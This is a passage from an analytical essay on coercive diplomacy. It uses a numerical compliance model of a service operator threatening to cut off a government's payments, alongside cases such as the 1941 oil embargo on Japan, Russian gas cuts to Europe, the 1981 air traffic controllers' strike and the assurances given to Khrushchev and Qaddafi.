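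In practice, a Japanese importer needed both an export license and permission to spend frozen dollars. A committee of State, Treasury and Justice Department officials under Dean Acheson had to grant that permission, and it did not act on the applications. On 30 July a State Department official, George Luthringer, had proposed that Washington issue no licenses for two weeks and then let Japan exchange silk for a limited amount of oil. This trade never began. In mid-August Acheson reported that Japan had applied to buy oil worth $2.1 million. Only $180,000 of this had export licenses, and his committee was blocking even that by withholding the money.

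Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, which closed off the obvious alternatives. Japan's oil imports fell from 5.9 million kiloliters in 1940 to 1.33 million in 1941. Nobody in Washington announced a complete embargo or gave Japan a deadline. When the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, protested on 28 August, Roosevelt told him that Japan could still buy oil within its quota.

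Japan's leaders nevertheless felt intense urgency. Record puts the stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, so every month of waiting used up roughly 4 to 6 percent of it. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough fuel for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who directed economic planning, warned on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even under strict rationing. According to *Data commentary* from JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, the war minister told students on 12 September to save fuel.

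Japan had other reasons for haste besides oil. In late 1941 it had about 70 percent as much naval tonnage as the United States, but its planners expected the ratio to fall to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The best season for military operations was approaching, and the army feared that a long delay would expose its forces in Manchuria to a Soviet attack.

At first this urgency worked partly in America's favor. *Japan's Decision for War*, an American official history by Morton, reports that Nagano doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory before its oil ran out. He advised the government to give up its alliance with Germany and Italy and come to terms with the United States. In early August the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposed meeting Roosevelt in person. Washington answered that the two governments must first settle the issues between them.

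But the shortage was also an argument for war. The government decided on 6 September to continue the talks while completing its preparations for war by the end of October. The army and navy chiefs then asked for a final decision by 15 October. A new cabinet under General Hideki Tojo set a deadline of 25 November for an agreement and later extended it by four days. Japan's leaders set all these dates themselves and did not need an American ultimatum to know that time was short. By autumn they were asking how long they could safely negotiate before attacking.

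Japan's troops in China were the main obstacle to a settlement. Washington insisted that Japan withdraw them as well as those in Indochina. Konoye urged Tojo, then war minister, to "give in for a time" on this point, but Tojo refused and the cabinet resigned. In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina at once if the United States supplied oil and stayed out of its negotiations with China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull considered the offer close to an American surrender. It resembled the partial acceptance that George and Simons list among the risks of an ultimatum.

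Japan's leaders also doubted that a withdrawal would end the pressure. Record notes that the United States had never recognized Japan's puppet state in Manchuria. If Washington used oil to get Japan out of China, it might use it again over Manchuria, or even Korea. In the compliance inequality, D was enormous, and q and F were also high.

Japan could shorten the substitution time by going to war. The Dutch and British possessions had the oil that Japan lacked, and Dutch and British forces were too weak to defend them. Japan's navy believed it could not safely leave American forces on the flank of its advance, so the plan came to include attacks on the Philippines and Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders knew they were unlikely to win a long war. They hoped to take the territory quickly and fortify it so well that the United States would negotiate rather than accept the losses needed to retake it.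 Carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, a little over four months after the freeze.

### What historians still dispute

Historians disagree about who decided on a complete embargo. The usual account is that Roosevelt wanted to restrict oil exports and his officials cut them off entirely, through confusion or Acheson's defiance. The US National Archives' Prologue Magazine likewise describes how lower-level officials turned the freeze into a full trade embargo. Lehmann (2009) concludes instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the end of the First World War.

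The evidence also makes it hard to believe the usual account, in which Acheson acted alone. At a cabinet meeting on 24 July, Roosevelt declined to exempt oil from the freeze and said that officials could change how they applied it from day to day. Undersecretary of State Sumner Welles told Acheson to leave the Japanese applications unanswered for the time being, and kept the president informed. This shows more clearly that Roosevelt tolerated the embargo than that he had wanted it from the start, since he had warned the cabinet only days earlier that stopping the oil could lead to war across the Pacific.

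Scholars also dispute whether Roosevelt meant the embargo to influence Japan at all. In *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), Marc Trachtenberg argues that Roosevelt used the conflict with Japan as a back door into the war against Germany, though he dismisses the charge that Roosevelt arranged the attack on Pearl Harbor. Dan Reiter replies that Roosevelt wanted to deter and coerce Japan. If Trachtenberg is right, the embargo was hardly a failure of coercive diplomacy, because Roosevelt did not need Japan to comply.

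In *American reaction*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Akira Iriye suggests that the United States increased the pressure for another purpose, to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. Japan did not attack, but its leaders had already decided on 2 July to move south first, so the embargo can only partly explain why.

American officials may have misjudged the danger. According to a 1941 U.S. State Department memorandum, the German-Soviet war had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the East Indies. This was correct for the first few months, but Japan was drawing down its oil and preparing its forces during that time, so the absence of an immediate attack was poor evidence that the embargo was safe.

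The hardest question is how far the embargo caused the war. On 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The army had been training troops for tropical operations since December 1940, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff had been studying an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. 안 argues that diplomacy could not have reconciled Japanese and American aims in East Asia. George and Simons think that closer control of the oil supply might have led to a negotiated settlement, but they acknowledge the view that the events of 1941 determined only when the war began.

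The embargo very probably affected the timing of Japan's attack. Morton reports that in mid-August, within weeks of the freeze, the Japanese army and navy agreed for the first time on an offensive strategy against a coalition of enemies. Nobody can say whether Japan would otherwise have attacked in 1942 or not at all. With oil, Japan would have had less reason to hurry, but it would still have wanted the resources of Southeast Asia and would still have been falling behind in the naval race.

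### When the target can strike

The compliance inequality cannot explain an attack, because it gives the target only two choices, to comply or to endure the threat. Suppose the government in the running example could also seize the operator's control rooms and force the staff to keep payments running, at an expected cost of 45. This figure includes the damage, the anger of other governments and the risk that the attempt will fail. At the baseline, complying has an expected cost of 30 + 12 + 10 = 52, and enduring the threat has an expected cost of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The inequality therefore predicts that the government will comply, but seizing the control rooms has a lower expected cost than either choice.

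| Change from the baseline | Complying | Enduring | Striking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 60 | 45 | Strikes |
| The loss from a cutoff doubles to 200 | 62 | 120 | 45 | Strikes |
| The operator offers an inducement worth 10 | 42 | 60 | 45 | Complies |
| The government is certain that service will continue if it complies | 42 | 60 | 45 | Complies |
| The government has 15 days of reserves | 44.5 | 15 | 45 | Endures |

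Doubling the threatened loss does not help the operator. It makes enduring the cutoff much worse for the government, but it also makes complying worse, because the government still sees some chance of losing the service after it gives in. Striking might also become less attractive if a failed attempt would bring on the larger cutoff, but the operator cannot count on that. A modest inducement or a believable assurance works better here because it makes complying more attractive than striking.

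Delay may also make a strike more difficult. If the operator is adding guards and moving staff abroad, the loss from striking might grow by 1 a day, and after a week striking would be no better than complying. Ministers who favor a strike would therefore press for an immediate decision, as the Japanese chiefs of staff did in September 1941. An operator that increases the urgency at this point may strengthen the ministers' argument.

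Reserves remove much of the reason for a strike in this example, because the government can wait. Japan's reserves also gave its diplomats several months to negotiate, but its fleet needed the same fuel, and each month of talks left less of it for a war.

A target can strike only what it can reach. A government can seize a control room in its own capital, but it gains nothing if the software runs on servers in another country. It may then act against something it can reach, such as the operator's local staff or a competitor's payment network. Japan could not seize the oil fields of Texas and California, so it attacked the Dutch East Indies.

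## Fear of unacceptable escalation

A target fears unacceptable escalation when it expects refusal to bring something worse than it has suffered so far, would rather comply than endure it, and believes the coercer will follow through. George and Simons judge whether the threatened outcome is unacceptable by comparing it with what the target would get by giving in, so a coercer can sometimes make an otherwise tolerable threat unacceptable by offering better terms.

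During the missile crisis, American combat forces were gathering in the southern United States when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba. George and Simons believe that the buildup and the loss of the plane convinced Khrushchev that stronger American action might be imminent. In early 1965 Johnson's advisers hoped for a similar effect in Hanoi. They expected the threat to North Vietnam's industries to be truly coercive. But the first air attacks were limited and American diplomatic signals were cautious, and North Vietnam's leaders showed little concern about what might follow.

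### Potency and credibility

A threat is potent if carrying it out would hurt the target badly enough, and credible if the target believes that the coercer will carry it out. After the 1986 air strikes on Libya, President Reagan warned that the United States would strike again if Libya kept supporting terrorism, but his administration did not follow through. Libya therefore had growing reason to doubt that another strike would come, even though it had good reason to think one would be painful.

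In the compliance inequality, L measures potency and p measures credibility. Suppose the government in the running example comes to suspect a bluff, and p falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The right side becomes (0.3 − 0.1) × 100 = 20, which is less than the 42 the government would lose by complying, so it resists. To make it comply by raising potency alone, the operator would have to threaten a loss of more than 210, up from 84. Halving p multiplies the necessary loss by 2.5 because the government still sees a 0.1 chance of losing the service if it complies, so complying now lowers the chance of loss by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

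An operator whose threat isn't believed may be tempted to threaten greater damage. This can make the threat even less believable, because causing more damage would bring the operator more lost business, lawsuits and public anger, making it less likely to follow through.

### Punishment and denial

A threat can also be potent in two ways. Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* distinguishes punishment, which hurts a country's civilians and economy until its leaders give way, from denial, which convinces the leaders that their plan will fail. Despite its name, a service-denial threat is usually a threat of punishment in Pape's sense. Stopping a country's payments would cause hardship for pensioners and shopkeepers, but it would not prevent the government from keeping the data center.

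A cutoff amounts to denial when the target needs the service to do what the coercer objects to. De Gaulle's army could not stay in the Aosta Valley without American supplies. If the seized data center runs only on software that the operator controls, the operator can disable the software and leave the government with useless machines. Denial lowers D, because the target loses less by giving up something that no longer serves its purpose, whereas punishment raises L. If the loss of the software cuts D from 30 to 5, the government loses 5 + 12 = 17 by complying. It then yields even when p is only 0.3 and the right side is 20.

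Pape studied 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991 and concluded that punishment rarely, if ever, works. He argues that in a serious dispute both sides want above all to win, because victory lets their leaders get whatever else they want. Bombing a city barely changes the enemy's chance of winning, so the enemy's leaders have a reason to endure the damage. They lose that reason if they see that they cannot win.

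American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not stop the insurgency in the south. The bombing of 1972 killed fewer civilians and destroyed less of the economy, yet North Vietnam returned to the negotiating table. Pape attributes the difference to North Vietnam's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which air power and the South Vietnamese army could defeat together. The success may have been smaller than it looks, however. Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that the peace agreement Hanoi signed after the last of that bombing was virtually identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

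Pape allows that hurting civilians may have worked in only one case, Kosovo in 1999. NATO's bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians and damaged the economy. But he thinks Milošević was more afraid of an invasion, because NATO had widened the supply roads in Albania and placed over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Because Milošević faced both pressures at once, the case cannot show which one made him give in.

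Critics have questioned how neatly such pressures can be separated. A payment cutoff, for example, hurts the public and may also leave the government unable to pay the soldiers guarding the data center. According to War on the Rocks, scholars often found Pape's categories too mechanistic. An Air University article that borrows the title of Pape's book, *Bombing to Win*, replies that strategic bombing can be effective and that denial is difficult to achieve, especially in the nuclear age. Pape largely accepts the second point, saying that coercion is seldom much quicker or cheaper than winning the war outright, even when it works.

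Another objection is that Pape's 40 campaigns leave out threats that worked before the bombing began, the same gap that Drezner found in the record of economic sanctions. Pape's explanation also fits a government that has staked its future on a piece of territory better than it fits a company disputing an invoice with its software supplier. The company probably does not want victory above all, and may pay the invoice.

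### Seizing the prize, and the cost of carrying out the threat

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that threats are more likely to work when the coercer can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute, or when it can carry out its threat without much harm to itself. The argument was developed to explain why nuclear weapons, despite their power, seem to be of so little use for compellence. A nuclear attack would destroy a disputed city rather than capture it. It would also bring the coercer sanctions, isolation and new enemies, which few coercers would accept because their own survival is seldom at stake.

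Their evidence comes from Sechser's collection of military threats. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their 2017 book, counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the coercer used no force. By this strict standard, coercers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time and those without them 32 percent. After adjusting for factors such as the stakes and the conventional military balance, the estimated rates are 29 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In several of the failures, the target would have lost little by complying. North Korea did not release the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 despite US threats, and Iran did not release the American embassy hostages in 1979.

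Downes and Glaser object that these statistics measure the effect of owning nuclear weapons, when they should measure the effect of threatening to use them. Among actual nuclear threats, they find three plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which each side got some of what it wanted.

A cutoff usually fails the first of Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions. Stopping a country's payments does not give an operator back its building, or any way to take it if the government holds out. The exception is a dispute over something the operator can reach through its own systems, such as copied software that needs the operator's servers to run. A cutoff may well meet the second condition, since carrying it out can take only a few commands. The most important case for cutoffs is therefore a threat that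 is easy to carry out, made by a coercer that cannot seize anything. Nuclear weapons fail both conditions, so their poor record cannot show whether such a threat works.

Surprise may be more relevant. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) distinguishes threats that a target could foresee when it entered the crisis from threats that surprise it. A surprised target has to reconsider, because it did not weigh that danger when it entered the dispute. For example, a government might seize a data center without realizing that the same company ran its pension payments, and then be surprised by a threat to stop those payments. Few governments would repeat that mistake, and others would learn from it.

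### Are cheap threats weak threats?

Sechser and Fuhrmann treat a low cost of action as an advantage, but Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cheap Threats* (2016), a book about American coercion of weak states that Sechser reviews in detail. Chamberlain argues that since the later years of the Cold War, the United States has made force cheaper to use by relying on professional soldiers, contractors, precision weapons and drones, and by borrowing to pay for its wars. Even a half-hearted coercer would make a threat that costs little to make and carry out, so such a threat is weak evidence of how much the coercer cares. Her case studies suggest that Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi believed the Americans might bomb them but would tire of it and give up.

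Chamberlain found that 55 percent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and only 25 percent afterward. Sechser notes that this comparison rests on 19 cases, eleven during the Cold War and eight after it, and that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a rumored American nuclear ultimatum ever reached China in 1953. American ships sent to the Mediterranean in 1970 were meant to deter the Soviet Union, and Jordanian resistance and mechanical breakdowns stopped Syria's tanks. The third is the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. If these three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent, close to the later rate.

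He also criticizes the logic. If the United States could really use force with little sacrifice, its enemies would have no reason to doubt that it would keep going. They doubted it because defeating them would take a long ground war, which still demanded great sacrifice. President Obama said publicly in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi knew the limits of American resolve. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, see the same difficulty in cyberattacks, because a target has less reason to give in if it thinks its opponent chose a weapon that requires little sacrifice in order to avoid a greater one.

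Sechser's reading of the evidence is more convincing, but both views lead to a similar warning for an operator. The government in the running example will care less that the operator can stop payments with a few commands than whether the operator can keep them stopped for as long as it takes to find a substitute. A cutoff that is easy to start but hard to sustain raises the same doubt as a bombing campaign without ground troops.

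### What limits escalation by cutoff

The operator's first expense is lost revenue. Suppose the operator loses fees worth 2 a day during a cutoff and values the data center at 30. The government may reason that the operator will give up after 15 days, when the lost fees equal the value of the data center. Since the cutoff harms the government by 5 a day, it would then expect to lose 75 instead of 100. The right side of the inequality falls to (0.6 − 0.1) × 75 = 37.5, and the government resists.

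The coercer may also depend on the system it threatens to stop. A payment company's staff and suppliers receive their money through its network, and a company that controls power dispatch needs electricity for its computers. This dependence is more likely when the service is more essential, so more potent threats also tend to do the coercer more harm if carried out. An operator can avoid this problem if it can cut off one customer and leave the rest of the system running, as the United States did when it ended Ukrainian access to satellite images.

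Retaliation adds to the operator's losses. A government can freeze the operator's bank accounts, arrest its managers, cancel its licenses or cut off something it needs. Even if retaliation wouldn't restore the service, the prospect of it may keep the operator from carrying out the threat, and a government that knows this will lower its estimate of p.

A complete cutoff creates a different difficulty because it leaves the coercer with nothing worse to threaten. The oil embargo left the United States in that position toward Japan. The coercer can then threaten only to let the loss continue, and that threat weakens each day as the target gets closer to a substitute. The table compares several ways for the operator to proceed if the government loses 5 a day without payments, needs 20 days to find a substitute, and begins looking when the operator first stops the service. Complying still costs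 42, and r is still 0.1.

| What the operator does | Loss still to come | Chance that defiance brings it | Expected loss avoided by complying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a total cutoff, which the government thinks is a bluff | 100 | 0.3 | 20 | Resists |
| Threatens to stop half of all payments | 50 | 0.9 | 40 | Resists |
| Stops payments for one day, restores them, and threatens a total cutoff | 95 | 0.6 | 47.5 | Yields |
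| Stops all payments, at the start | 100 | 1 | 90 | Yields |
| Stops all payments, after 10 days | 50 | 1 | 45 | Yields |
| Stops all payments, after 11 days | 45 | 1 | 40.5 | Resists |

The threat to stop half of all payments does twice as well as the threat to stop them all, because the government believes the smaller threat. The one-day interruption does better still, because it proves that the operator is willing to act, uses up only a twentieth of the threatened loss, and shows that the operator can turn the service back on.

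A total cutoff exerts the most initial pressure, but the operator can benefit from it for only about ten days. Public anger would shorten this period. If the cutoff makes surrender so humiliating that D rises from 30 to 60, the government's loss from complying is 72, and it yields only during the first four days. A cutoff that does permanent damage is worse for the operator. If the cutoff destroys the account records, the operator cannot restore the service whatever the government does, so p and r are both 1 and the right side is zero.

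Schelling described threats that "leave something to chance", in which the coercer creates a growing risk of disaster that it does not fully control. *Standoffs* observes, however, that leaders usually prefer to keep control. An operator could also set the service to stop automatically unless someone renews it. This raises p, but may also raise r if the service can still stop after the target has complied.

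### Threats that can be made openly

Cyberattacks can stop the same services as a cutoff, but they work less well as threats. Lonergan and Poznansky list several reasons: victims have trouble telling who attacked them, most attacks do limited and reversible damage, and an attacker cannot announce its plans without endangering its access to the target's systems. The last problem is the most fundamental, because the target can repair any flaw the attacker names, but cannot judge how much it has to fear if the attacker names none.

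An article on cyber weapons in War on the Rocks describes the same dilemma but argues that an attacker with many such weapons can benefit from it. The attacker can reveal one weapon, and so lose the use of it, to demonstrate both its skill and its willingness to accept a loss. This works only for an attacker with weapons to spare, and the target still has to guess what the others would do.

Unlike a cyberattacker, a legitimate operator of a payment service can say exactly what it will switch off and when, because its power to stop payments does not depend on a secret flaw that the government could fix with an update. The government would have to replace the service or seize the controls. Reversibility also helps the operator, because a customer whose service only the operator can restore has something to gain by complying. In a cyberattack, reversibility is a weakness, because a victim that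 can quickly repair the damage has little to fear. However, the operator's warning gives the target time to prepare.

### Russian gas, 2021–23

Russia's cuts to gas deliveries to Europe are the largest recent test of using a cutoff to apply pressure. In 2021 the European Union imported about 155 billion cubic meters of Russian gas, which was about 45 percent of its gas imports and nearly 40 percent of its gas consumption. Most of it came through pipelines owned or supplied by Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company.

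Gazprom reduced its gas supply to Europe in stages. In the autumn of 2021 it met its long-term contracts but sold little gas beyond them, and it left its storage sites in Europe unusually empty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Western governments imposed sanctions, President Putin ordered buyers in "unfriendly" countries to pay through a Russian bank that would convert their money into rubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom cut them off in late April. It soon cut off Finland and buyers in the Netherlands and Denmark for the same reason. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity in June and 20 percent in July, then stopped it altogether at the end of August.

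The threat was potent. The European benchmark gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to about €340 in late August 2022. Factories that used a lot of gas reduced production or closed, and by early 2023 EU governments had set aside around €650 billion to shield households and companies from energy costs. No one could still doubt that Russia would carry out its threats.

Yet the European Union added to its sanctions, banned most imports of Russian oil, and continued to arm Ukraine. It also replaced the gas faster than most people had expected. Europe's imports of liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, rose about 60 percent in 2022, while EU gas consumption fell about 13 percent. Germany opened its first floating import terminal that December, less than a year after deciding to build one. In 2023 the EU bought only about 43 billion cubic meters of gas from Russia,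 and by that summer the benchmark price had fallen to about €30.

Europe was lucky that the winter of 2022–23 was mild and that China, still under pandemic restrictions, bought less liquefied gas than usual. A cold winter and strong Asian demand would have made the loss of Russian gas much worse, but even that seems very unlikely to have persuaded Europe to abandon Ukraine.

The demand that buyers accept a new payment procedure had some success. Large buyers such as Eni in Italy and Uniper in Germany agreed to it and, for the time being, kept their gas. The concession was small, since they could still pay in euros. Russia used its gas supply to obtain this change in paperwork, but could not obtain a change in policy toward the war that year. Dependence does not explain who gave in, because Bulgaria relied on Russia for most of its gas and refused even the new payment procedure.

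Gazprom also undermined its own threat. It blamed the Nord Stream reductions on a missing turbine and then on an oil leak, and a Kremlin spokesman did not openly link full deliveries to the lifting of sanctions until September. By then the pipeline was shut and Russia had little left to withhold from Germany. On 26 September explosions, which investigators have not attributed to Gazprom, wrecked both lines of Nord Stream 1. This made Gazprom's largest cutoff practically irreversible, so it could no longer offer to reopen the pipeline as a reward.

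The harm to the coercer came late because high prices at first more than made up for the volume lost to the cuts. But the pipelines from the fields that supplied Europe did not lead to China, so Gazprom could not send the gas elsewhere. Germany took control of the company's German subsidiary in April 2022, and in 2023 Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years, of about 629 billion rubles.

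### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

In the gas dispute, a state withheld fuel. Workers who run an essential service can also withhold their labor, as federal air traffic controllers in the United States did in August 1981. Their union, PATCO, wanted a raise of $10,000 a year for each member, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. The government had offered much less, and the members had overwhelmingly rejected a tentative agreement. About 13,000 of some 17,500 controllers walked out on 3 August.

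Their threat looked strong, since airliners cannot fly safely through crowded skies without controllers, and few outsiders could do the job. But the government had prepared for a strike. It used supervisors, non-striking controllers and several hundred military controllers, and limited the number of flights at the busiest airports. Airlines flew about half their usual schedule at first and soon around three quarters.

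Strikes by federal employees were illegal, and on the first day President Reagan threatened to fire any controllers who did not return within 48 hours. Fewer than a tenth of the strikers came back, so his ultimatum mostly failed too, even though it was clear and he meant it. He then dismissed more than 11,000 people. The union lost its legal right to represent controllers in October and never recovered.

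The controllers had overestimated how much service the government needed. They compared a normal day's traffic with none, but the government only had to keep enough aircraft flying for the public to tolerate the disruption. The number of trained controllers did not recover for years. A target can therefore be able to resist well before the end of its substitution time, if a poor substitute is good enough. The strikers had also used their whole threat at once. In 1968 the union had slowed traffic by strictly following the rules on the distance between aircraft, which put pressure on the government while the controllers kept their jobs.

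The government was concerned about more than the size of the loss, because it employed millions of other people and giving in to an illegal strike would have invited more such strikes. In the notation, q and F were high, so even a modest settlement looked expensive once the strike had begun.

The comparison with automated infrastructure is imperfect because the strikers controlled only their own labor. The government kept the radar, radios and control towers, and could assign other people to operate them. The operator of an automated service also controls the machines and may be the only one who still knows how to run them, which would make replacement harder. However, although a government can't persuade a computer to return to work as it might a striker, it can sometimes seize the computer, and a company with one head office and a bank account is easier to coerce than 13,000 individual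 strikers.

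## Room for the target to yield

Reagan's ultimatum to the striking air traffic controllers implied that those who returned in time would keep their jobs, but it offered nothing else. They would have had to go back publicly without the raise they had struck for.

A coercer can make it easier for a target to yield by accepting a face-saving form of compliance that the target's leaders can defend to their supporters, by offering an inducement, or by giving an assurance that yielding will end the matter. The controllers had only the assurance. In the compliance inequality, face-saving reduces the humiliation included in D, an inducement raises B, and an assurance lowers q and r, the chances that compliance will bring new demands or a cutoff anyway. Jakobsen's ideal policy includes both an assurance and an inducement. The two are easy to confuse, but a government that expects a second demand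 may take an inducement for meeting the first as a sign that more demands are coming.

### Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 1991

Khrushchev received all three. On 27 October 1962 Kennedy wrote to him that the United States would give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under United Nations supervision. That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this promise secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles the next day.

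Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was the assurance. It also saved face for Khrushchev, who could say that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and that Cuba was now safe. The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles was the inducement. Because that trade was secret, it saved face for Kennedy but did nothing for Khrushchev's public standing. The United States removed the Jupiters about six months later, and Kennedy's officials would not admit the trade for 25 years.

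*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, argues that the pledge mattered more than the Jupiters. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask the Presidium, the Soviet Union's top leadership, to accept Kennedy's letter without the missile trade. This is good evidence of what Khrushchev wanted, but it doesn't show that his colleagues would have agreed. He had also publicly demanded the Jupiters' removal that same day.

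Khrushchev's reasons for believing the pledge are less obvious, since the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba by exiles only eighteen months earlier. After Kennedy made the pledge, Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Washington never turned it into a formal agreement, though it kept its word. Khrushchev probably believed Kennedy partly because the Soviet Union could have retaliated elsewhere, for instance against West Berlin, if he had broken the promise, an option few targets have.

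The American government offered Saddam Hussein little or nothing in the Gulf crisis, as George and Simons note, and was determined not to reward the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam had also made his own retreat harder by declaring Kuwait a province of Iraq. On 9 January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker handed the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter from President Bush. Aziz read it and refused to take it to Baghdad because of its tone.

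American officials said they would not attack if Iraq withdrew completely from Kuwait. This assurance was weak because they also talked about containing Iraq's army and weapons programs afterward, so Saddam could expect the pressure to continue. Better terms might not have changed his mind. France proposed a last-minute plan that included an international conference on the Middle East, which would have let him claim a gain for the Palestinians. The United States and Britain opposed the plan, and Iraq did not take it up.

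### Why power weakens an assurance

Schelling thought assurances were harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. A coercer that wants to deter can show restraint in advance by staying where it is. A coercer that tells its opponent to move back a mile has to convince the opponent that it won't then demand a second mile, and Schelling could suggest little except a long record of keeping one's word.

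Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes the problem worse. A strong coercer is more likely to win a fight, so the target believes its threats. But the coercer also has less to fear from starting another dispute later, so the target doubts its promises. Suppose the operator in the running example becomes more powerful, and the government now puts the chance of a cutoff after defiance at 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the chance of a cutoff after compliance also rises by 0.2, to 0.3, the right side of the inequality is still (0.8 − 0.3) × 100 = 50. The government has no more reason to comply than before, and if it also fears more demands, it has less.

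Sechser argues that weak targets refuse a demand in order to look tough and discourage the next one. Cebul and colleagues argue that targets refuse because they expect another demand whatever they do, so they may as well keep what they have. They say a strong coercer can ease this fear by building a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping past bargains and not returning for more. Such a reputation is evidence that the coercer's aims are limited. It also gives the coercer a reason to keep its promises, because breaking one would make later targets harder to persuade.

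Otto von Bismarck is an imperfect historical example of restraint. He took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later used treaties to reassure Germany's neighbors, but Germany under him annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871.

A survey of 1,028 Americans tested the argument in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the story took this to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

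The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. All of them read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands, but some were told that China had kept to the deal and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist.

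| Average change in respondents' answers | When China is the stronger side | When China has kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.45 | −0.07, which could be chance |
| Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

These estimates adjust for age, party, education and similar factors. A record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not noticeably weaken the threat. As predicted, power strengthened the threat and weakened the assurance, but the first effect was about twice as large, so on balance power helped China. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so belief in the threat had plenty of room to grow. A coercer whose threats everyone already believes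 would gain less from extra power and might lose more.

The effects are modest. China's record alone accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in respondents' trust in the assurance, though a single episode in a short story would be unlikely to explain much more. The respondents were also not leaders, and the loss of the islands they were asked to concede would have fallen on Japan. To measure trust in the assurance, respondents were asked whether China would carry out the threatened pressure anyway (r in the inequality), whereas the theory is mostly about further demands (q). The experiment therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the fear that one concession leads to another.

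### Iraq, Libya and Iran

Pauly calls the conflict between threats and promises the assurance dilemma, and explains how even a sincere coercer can face it. A coercer may attach the same punishment to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. It may be unable to restrain allies or domestic rivals who want to punish the target anyway. Or the target's concession may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or greedier. The matching remedies are to tie each demand to its own punishment, to restrain those allies and rivals, and to tell the target how much the coercer already knows.

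Iraq in the 1990s had all of these problems. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he made concessions on his weapons programs but tried to reveal only what he thought the inspectors had already found. He stopped making concessions when he concluded that no amount of compliance would get the sanctions lifted. Aziz complained that Iraq could go from 20 percent compliance to 70 percent without any change in the other side's position. American officials encouraged this belief by suggesting that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam was in power.

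Coercive diplomacy went better in Libya, at first. Muammar Qaddafi was interested in a bargain by 2003 but suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. Over many months, the two governments negotiated without officials who wanted to overthrow him. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had supplied Libya's nuclear program. Qaddafi had less to fear from confessing, since his opponents already knew much of what he would admit. He repeatedly asked for assurances that Washington would not seek to change his regime, received them, and gave up his weapons programs.

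In 2011 the United States and Britain joined a military intervention that helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Pauly says that they reneged on the assurance, while Cebul and colleagues say only that they arguably did. The intervening governments could answer that they were responding to Qaddafi's attacks on an uprising, and that nobody had promised in 2003 to protect him from his own people. That distinction would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to give up its weapons.

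North Korea publicly treated Libya as a warning against disarming. When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korean disarmament in 2018, state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up. But North Korea had first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it wanted one.

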